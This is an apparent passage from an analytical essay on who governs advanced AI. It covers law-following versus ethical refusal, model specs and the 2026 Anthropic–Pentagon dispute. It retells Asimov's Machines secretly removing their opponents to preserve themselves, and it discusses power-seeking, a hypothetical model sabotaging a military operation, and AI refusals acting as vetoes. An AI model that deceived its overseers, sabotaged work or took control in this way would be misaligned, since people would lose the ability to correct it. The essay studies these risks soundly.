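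A law-following machine wouldn't have to refuse in most of these cases. Breaking a housing association's rule about garden ornaments is rarely a crime, so O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal would let an agent help. But in the journalist's case, if the censorship is legal, a machine that follows that country's law has to refuse her, and only an ethical machine would help. Combined with Hall's results, the study suggests that models may assist a government with repression when the work looks routine, but refuse to help its victims because their requests seem to involve breaking a rule.

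### Machines that rule for people's own good

Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) shows how giving machines better morals and more freedom to act on them could itself lead to rule by machines. The first duty of Asimov's robots is not to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. Obeying people comes second and protecting themselves third.

In the story, set in 2052, four great Machines run the world's economy, and war and hunger have disappeared. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, worries about some small errors. There is too much steel, a canal is behind schedule and a mercury mine is in trouble. He suspects that members of an anti-Machine movement have been ignoring the Machines' instructions, and he wants to outlaw the movement.

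The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells Byerley that the Machines already allow for people disobeying them, so the errors must be deliberate. The Machines have extended their first law from individual people to humanity as a whole. They believe humanity would suffer if anyone destroyed them, so they protect themselves by easing their opponents out of important positions, with as little harm as possible. They haven't told anyone, because the knowledge would hurt people's pride. Byerley keeps his title but no longer decides anything important. He finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

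These Machines end up in charge because their law requires them to prevent harm as well as to avoid causing it. They aren't malfunctioning, and they have a stronger moral constraint than most people do. But a machine that must prevent all harm to humanity, and can foresee harm better than anyone, has a reason to control whatever might cause it, including voters. This is instrumental convergence, in which a machine seeks control as a means to its goal, and it happens here even though the goal is kind. The Machines' control would be dangerous even if they were usually right, because nobody could correct them when they were wrong. Their opponents lose their jobs without learning why, so they can't appeal.

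One remedy is to give machines a separate constraint against holding power, however good the reason. Such a machine would take no more access than its task needed, do nothing to keep its position, and let people replace it even if it predicted that they would choose badly. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that developers might find it easier to train a preference against AIs holding power than one for a very specific outcome. They also favour giving a machine several independent safety traits, such as honesty and deference to humans, so that the failure of one need not be catastrophic.

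The constraint has to limit the machine's own conduct. If developers gave it the goal of minimising the power of machines, it might seize every data centre in the country to stop other machines from doing so. Similarly, a soldier ordered to prevent every shooting of prisoners may conclude that he needs to command the army, whereas one who is only forbidden to shoot them can comply by putting down his gun.

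Even so, the constraint has limits. A system that pays the pensions and balances the grid has power because nobody can replace it, and its restraint doesn't give people the trained staff to take over. Refusing orders is also a way of using power. If the army's drones refuse to surround the parliament, they help decide who governs. When an AI project manager refuses a general's order, the general can still turn to humans, who can refuse too. But in an army with no humans left, the machines' refusal would amount to a veto over the government. Such a veto would be much easier to accept if people had publicly set its terms beforehand and could change them by a lawful procedure.

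### What the developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that combine the three designs of obedience, law-following and moral refusal. O'Keefe and colleagues quote both companies' documents as early signs of the law-following approach. Anthropic's 2023 constitution told its model to prefer responses less associated with illegal activity, and OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec stated that models "must not engage in illegal activity".

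The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 relies much more on judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values and act on them, but for now to give a higher priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, because training may have gone wrong without anyone noticing. Claude may refuse to help with something it considers wrong, even if Anthropic asks, but it must not express its disagreement by lying, sabotaging the work, escaping, or resisting shutdown or retraining. Under these rules, Claude could refuse to help with the unjust military operation but could not sabotage it.

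Coups have always needed many helpers, so Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of those many hands and refuse to help people take power illegitimately. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gained it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. An absolute rule forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, and Claude should also refuse to help Anthropic concentrate power illegitimately. Like the constraint against holding power, the absolute rules limit what Claude does and don't give it the goal of stopping others. However, the constitution applies only to Anthropic's general-access models, and a general planning a coup would presumably want one of the company's specialised models instead.

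OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's fundamental rules come first, then the instructions of companies that build products on its models, then those of users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says a core reason for the document is that the benefits and control of AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of a few". In the versions of late 2025, OpenAI also stated that humanity should control how people use AI, and that it would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or for eroding participation in civic life. Under the Model Spec, a model should have no goals beyond its instructions, including avoiding shutdown, gathering resources, or enforcing law or morality, for instance by whistleblowing.

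Anthropic also rules out unauthorised whistleblowing for the time being, so neither company's model should report the general to parliament on its own initiative. There is a good statistical reason for this. Suppose agents review a million military projects a year, ten of which belong to a coup plot, and judge each project correctly 99 per cent of the time. They would correctly flag about ten projects and wrongly flag about 10,000, so only about one accusation in 1,000 would be right. A mistaken accusation of treason can ruin somebody, whereas a mistaken refusal usually delays the work by an hour while an officer finds another way to do it. The argument would be weaker if the agents could report their suspicions to an inspector who checked them discreetly, and a government could set up such an office.

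These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, calls the Spec a "north star" towards which the company keeps adjusting its systems. The companies also wrote the rules and can change them. A promise to refuse illegitimate orders from Anthropic offers protection only to the extent that something would stop Anthropic's leaders from training a version of Claude without it.

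### Whether competition will erase the choice

Work on AI character, meaning a system's stable tendencies in ethically important situations, may be wasted if the market decides how machines behave. MacAskill and Davidson, who think AI character deserves far more work, call this the core objection to their view. Customers may want models that are as helpful as possible, and armies may want models that never refuse. A determined user can also split a forbidden task into pieces that look harmless, or retrain the model. If the objection is right, the people giving the orders will matter far more than the character of the machines that carry them out.

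MacAskill and Davidson accept that these pressures narrow developers' options but think plenty will remain. Companies with quite different models have all succeeded so far, and when AI becomes most powerful there may be only a few leading developers, or just one. They compare the developers to a company that chooses the personality of the world's future workforce. Users also often have no fixed preference. Someone who asks a model how to decide whom to vote for might be happy with many different answers.

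Some changes would also cost developers almost nothing. Constitutional crises are so rare that ordinary customers don't choose a model for how it behaves in one, so a developer could train its models to refuse to help with a coup without losing any noticeable revenue. But the general plotting a coup cares a great deal about that refusal and could look for a model without it. The refusal would help against him only if he had to buy his machines through people who wanted them to refuse.

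Early choices may also shape later demand. People who get used to assistants with ethical limits may be horrified by one that helps with cruelty and vote for laws against it, while people who get used to machines that simply do what they want will see a refusal as a defect. MacAskill and Davidson think both outcomes could be stable. They offer no direct evidence about AI, but public attitudes to nuclear power and facial recognition have changed a lot, so it is plausible that people's expectations of machines are not yet fixed.

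Finally, powerful people will make their own demands about how these machines behave. No American government will tolerate a machine that might try to overthrow it, and China's leaders won't want foreign armies to have machines that would help overthrow them. MacAskill and Davidson would rather settle these demands before a crisis than during one. They propose "compromise alignment", in which developers look for rules that a broad coalition of those with hard power can accept, then let everyone verify that the models follow them. Both parties in a disputed election would then know in advance what the army's machines would do.

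Such a compromise could keep rival governments and parties from fighting over the machines, but those with hard power might also agree on rules that suit only them. Citizens without armies or data centres would need another way to take part. MacAskill and Davidson wrote in March 2026 that nobody yet felt these pressures because AI was not powerful enough. The dispute that year between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of Claude suggests that the demands had already begun.

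## Who would govern advanced AI

Developers can train a model's refusals away, so it matters who controls a machine's rules as well as what the rules are. Governing a machine involves at least four powers: writing its specification, changing the specification later, stopping the system, and holding those who have the other three powers accountable by suing, fining, dismissing or jailing them.

Several people usually share the powers to decide how an AI system behaves, change it, shut it down and question those responsible for it. With an army's drones, for example, a developer trains the model and the generals add standing orders. The developer can change the model with an update, the defence minister can ground the drones, and parliament can question the minister. A coup would be much easier for someone who had all four powers, because he could remove any refusals trained into the model,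 ignore demands to ground the drones and dismiss the investigators.

The power to change a model's specification matters more in the long run than the power to write it, because whoever can change it can undo the original. The power to stop a model is cruder, since a regulator that can only ban a model can't repair it, although the threat of a ban may persuade the developer to do so. Holding people accountable happens after the harm, and works only if those responsible still have reason to fear a court or an election by then.

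Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that governing something doesn't mean controlling it absolutely. Governments mostly create incentives to behave well, and he thinks that with AI they should aim for "a modicum of order". That may be enough for fraud and faulty products, but it is a low standard for a machine that could help somebody take over a country, because the takeover might be impossible to reverse.

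### How to judge an arrangement

People who disagree about politics will also disagree about who should govern advanced AI. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) try to avoid this problem by asking how the arrival of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those priorities are now. For example, the weight someone should give economic equality would depend on the weight she gives it now and on the special circumstances superintelligence would create. A socialist and a libertarian start with very different weights, but the same circumstances may give both a reason to adjust them in the same direction.

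Bostrom and colleagues group their criteria under four headings. Efficiency covers gaining as much as possible and avoiding disasters. Allocation covers who gets the benefits. Population covers how many new minds, including digital ones, people create and how they treat them. Process covers whether those in charge can decide wisely and fast enough.

Even the criteria for efficiency can conflict. Superintelligent AI might find treatments for ageing, so people who would otherwise die soon have a strong reason to want it quickly. But developers who race to build it may neglect safety research and refuse to wait for tests. Superintelligent AI might also make possible a cheap weapon that could destroy humanity, and governments could contain such a weapon only with unusual surveillance and cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues suggest strengthening global institutions, but also mention favouring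 a path that gives one actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world in an emergency. That actor would also be very well placed to carry out the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe.

### Six proposals

The table shows roughly who would hold each power under six proposals.

| Proposal | Writes the specification | Changes it | Can stop the system | Holds people answerable |
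|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private oversight | Developer | Developer | Developer | Certifiers, government, courts |
| One national project | Government | Government | Government | Legislature, courts, voters |
| Deterrence | Each state or its companies | Each state or its companies | Also rival states, by sabotage | Rival states, by threats |
| International project | Member states | Member states | Member states | Member states |
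| Open global investment | Company | Company | Company or host government | Shareholders, host government |
| Control by citizens | Assembly or voters | Assembly or voters | Whoever runs the system | Voters |

Ball's own proposal, private oversight, changes the least. The government would license several private bodies to check whether developers take enough care. Participation would be voluntary, but developers who joined would get protection from lawsuits over what users do with their models. If a fraudster used a certified model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner could sue the fraudster but not the developer.

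Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, while competing private bodies could try different standards and methods. He would have these bodies oversee whole companies rather than particular models, partly because rules that single out models by size soon go out of date. Their oversight would then also cover models that a company uses only internally, and an executive might secretly make such a model loyal to someone.

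Developers would choose their own certifiers, who could compete for business by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Ball includes safeguards against this, but officials need considerable expertise to recognise a lenient certifier. The protection from lawsuits is also controversial. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and agrees with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that complying with regulation should not protect a company from liability.

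A government could instead run a single national project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that private companies could not protect such a technology from foreign spies and should not command it. A single project could also slow down without losing ground to a domestic competitor, and voters could dismiss the politicians in charge. However, the project would give the executive the power to write, change and stop the system, and a head of state is among the people most likely to plot an AI-enabled coup. Secrecy would make it hard for anyone else to intervene. Harry Truman, who was US vice-president during the Manhattan Project, learned what it was building only after he became president.

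In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage any rival that seemed about to gain sole control of superintelligence. They could start by spying, then interfere with the training and eventually attack the data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try to gain sole control. The three call this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

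An advantage of deterrence is that governments don't have to trust each other or sign anything. But a nuclear attack is hard to miss, whereas outsiders may not notice a breakthrough in AI. A rival might therefore attack too late, or attack a project that was no threat. If the chance of a mistaken attack were 5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent. Deterrence also does not protect people whose own government uses much weaker AI against them.

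An international body could try to replace the threats with rules. It might inspect data centres, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, or build the most advanced AI itself, as European countries jointly run the physics laboratory CERN. The case for such a body is that a race between countries can end only with an agreement that covers all the serious competitors. Inspectors could also look for the enormous numbers of chips needed to train the best models.

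Inspectors would have to watch many more sites every year. Ball expects an expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly 12 months, so a dangerous model that needed 100,000 chips this year might need 10,000 next year and 1,000 the year after. Inspectors also can't force a state to comply. North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A joint laboratory would have less need to inspect its own members, but they would have to agree on a single specification, and they could not stop a country that stayed outside.

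Bostrom proposed a less ambitious model in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Companies would develop the technology under ordinary corporate law and government regulation, but people anywhere could buy their shares. Foreign investors would get part of the profits and some influence, which would give their governments less reason to sabotage the companies. The model needs few new institutions, so it is probably the easiest of the six to start. But someone with $1,000 of shares in a $1 trillion company has only a billionth of the votes, and most people own no shares at all. Shareholders also rarely decide how a company trains its products. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but its managers still decide what Claude refuses.

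Citizens could decide more directly, by voting or through assemblies of people chosen by lot. Irish citizens' assemblies have recommended changes to the constitution that voters then approved in referendums. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a model should follow, and trained an experimental model on the result. Citizens have a better claim than a company's staff to decide what a machine should do in a disputed election, because the winner will govern them.

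Anthropic decided what to ask the citizens and what to do with their answer, so they only advised the company. A citizens' assembly would control a model only if the law required the developer to follow its decisions and somebody checked that the training had worked. An assembly would also meet for only a few weekends, while developers keep changing their models, so it would probably be most useful for setting a few durable rules, such as what the machines must do if two people both claim to be president.

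Governments could also combine these proposals by giving different powers to different bodies. It would probably be safest to let any one of several bodies stop a system, but require several to agree before anyone weakens its refusals. Letting one body stop a system alone would be dangerous if that system pays pensions and balances the power grid, since a mistaken stop could do more harm than the system would.

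### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most important real dispute over a machine's limits arose between Anthropic and a military customer, the US Department of Defense. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The military came to use Anthropic's model, Claude, in classified systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that led to the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

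According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that this would not include fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In February 2026, Anthropic refused a request from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to remove these limits. On 3 March, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which let the Pentagon bar contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Officials normally reserve that label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

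The Pentagon argues that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military fights. Emil Michael, its technology chief, complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him asking who is in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". The Pentagon also feared that soldiers could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Its position also has a democratic argument behind it, since Americans elect the president and Congress but not Anthropic.

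Anthropic argues that Congress wrote the law to deal with hostile suppliers, and that nobody has shown Anthropic to be one. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company says the government's reading of the law gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. "All lawful purposes" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because in a secret operation the executive branch usually decides first what the law allows, and a court may never hear about it.

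Good arguments support both a company's right to refuse to sell a product for a use it considers wrong and an army's right to refuse to buy a product it can't use as it wants. Two courts have given different answers to the harder question of whether the government may also keep the product out of its contractors' work.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on one of the two designations, which was made under a law about the risk that an adversary might compromise military systems. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking publicly about AI. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority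 didn't require hostile intent. The majority also thought the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law as well.

The court's majority pointed to an agency where Claude had declined to help researchers, and to a possible operation that Anthropic had objected to. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority asked only whether the Pentagon's fears were reasonable. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude once it was in use. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

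The court treated a developer's power to write and change the specification, which every developer has, as a possible security risk in itself. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions hinder it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Michael said that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed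 rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for that prediction. Unless the court intervenes, the upheld designation stays in force, while Lin's injunction blocks the other designation.

The military began replacing Claude without waiting for the courts. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the replacement was moving quickly and that the military had begun to use advanced models tuned for military work. In MacAskill and Davidson's imagined scenario, an army also changes suppliers when a model's character gets in its way, though that model, unlike Claude, had sabotaged an operation.

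The replacements may have limits too. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted limits on the same two subjects from another company. The reason could be the exact wording, who gets to interpret it, or the bad relations between Anthropic and the administration, but OpenAI's description of the contracts isn't detailed enough to tell.

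Neither side could make the other give way. Anthropic still writes Claude's specification, and the Pentagon can still stop using Claude. But the government has shown that it can make it expensive for a company to keep its limits. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars of business, although it still completed the largest public share offering on record in November. A smaller company that depended on defence contractors might have dropped its limits in February.

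### Who holds the powers in December 2026

Companies write and change the specifications of advanced models almost entirely by themselves. China is a partial exception because it has required since 2023 that content generated by public AI services uphold "core socialist values". No comparable American or European law specifies whom models should obey.

Companies also have most of the power to stop AI development. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models to do safety and security work. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he thinks developers have to slow down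 enough to proceed safely.

Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). For a trial period, when a newly trained model advances the state of the art, the company will also wait 14 days before using it to improve later models. These are real concessions, but they are voluntary, and the company could withdraw them on its own.

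The European Commission has the strongest legal power over models already on the market. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it from the European market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the Commission would have little power to stop a company from training a model in Texas and using it there to do research or advise a government.

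American law mostly holds AI developers accountable for what they disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over how it tests its models, and OpenAI called the suit unfair. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 while following a separate policy in practice.

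The federal government relies more on promises. Testing under President Trump's order of June 2026 is voluntary, as is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves through internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord also encourages companies to give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, which Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to do. thezvi doubts that either company has fully kept that promise, because both want to protect their trade secrets.

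There is even less that anyone could enforce between countries. In September, the United States and China set up a hotline for AI incidents, and Axios reported that they had also agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence. A hotline can keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would make deterrence less dangerous, but it doesn't let either government stop the other's projects. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security initiatives, warned in November that American negotiators should be careful about what they get in return for the information they share.

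### Proposals to change who can stop

On the same day in November, the leaders of the two companies made quite different proposals for who should be able to stop them. Amodei wants Congress to require independent testing and to let officials block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. He also proposes waiting about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve its successor, so that people have time to study it.

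As a rough illustration, suppose automated researchers could produce a new generation of models every 30 days, or about 12 a year. Anthropic's wait of 14 days would reduce this to about eight, and a wait of 90 days to three. The longer wait would slow development a great deal, but only at companies that the law covers.

The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objected that Amodei focuses on aligning AI but ignores the need to align the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports his complaint that expensive rules would protect established companies from newcomers. His worry about officials looks reasonable after the Pentagon dispute, since a government with the power to block dangerous models might call a model dangerous because it refuses orders. A law could reduce this risk by requiring the government to publish its reasons and by allowing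 a quick appeal to a court. But the Washington judges deferred heavily to the executive on national security, so an appeal might not help much.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in an essay that developers agree among themselves on limits to how far AI may surpass people. They would raise the limits as safeguards improved, starting with people's ability to reliably monitor what a model does. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay assigns no specific role to governments and doesn't explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

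They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, and one that gave it 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI adds that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code. Under an agreement that relied on such figures, competitors would have to trust each other's reports.

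### Whether anyone can stop

Advanced AI could also go ungoverned, because every company and country would like to slow down but would lose too much by doing it first. A simple game shows how this could happen. Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. For each outcome, the first number is how good it is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B slows down | B races |
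|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets one more point by racing than by slowing down, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 point each, although both would have preferred to slow down together and get 3 points each. Neither has to be greedy or careless for this to happen.

A law could change the result. If a regulator catches a racing company with probability *p* and fines it *F* points, slowing down becomes the better choice once *pF* is greater than 1. The regulator would have to catch more than half of offenders if the fine is 2, or more than one in five if it is 5. An agreement without inspectors or penalties leaves *pF* at zero, which is the main weakness of OpenAI's proposal and of the White House accord.

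Both companies describe delay as a competitive problem. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead, but at most about a quarter of the six to 12 months by which he thinks American companies usually lead Chinese ones. On his figures, a short delay therefore looks much riskier in competition with OpenAI or Google than with China.

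Some competitors kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing advanced models, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian site Actualno. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, but has since put new frontier releases on hold until it can detect misuse better. That autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

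The game is too pessimistic in some respects, though. Its companies choose once, while real ones watch each other for years and can reward restraint. Real companies may also lose customers or face new laws if their machines attack somebody. Amodei argues that careful companies attract better staff and that their competitors then copy them, which he calls a race to the top. He admits that the leading company has the most influence of this kind but that its lead also speeds up the whole field. Even so, two leading companies stopped important work in autumn 2026 without a law to make them, which would be hard to explain if competition left them no choice.

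The delay also cost less than one might expect. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced it, less than two weeks after they began trading. One day's price in such a volatile period proves little, but investors evidently didn't treat a six-week delay as a disaster. In an earlier pause, leading biologists called in 1974 for a halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and scientists largely observed it until they agreed on safety rules the following year. However, they had much less money at stake, and far fewer governments were competing.

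The evidence so far suggests that companies can pause for weeks at their own expense. It doesn't show that they could pause for a year, or that a company would have to pause if it didn't want to. Someone else would need the power to stop an unwilling company, and legislatures have been slow to provide it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The European Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but couldn't enforce the rules for general-purpose models until five years later.

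In January 2027, Democrats take control of Congress, which may improve the chances of a federal law. That month, Anthropic has to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to start training. It has promised to wait longer if they aren't, but it will be judging its own work.
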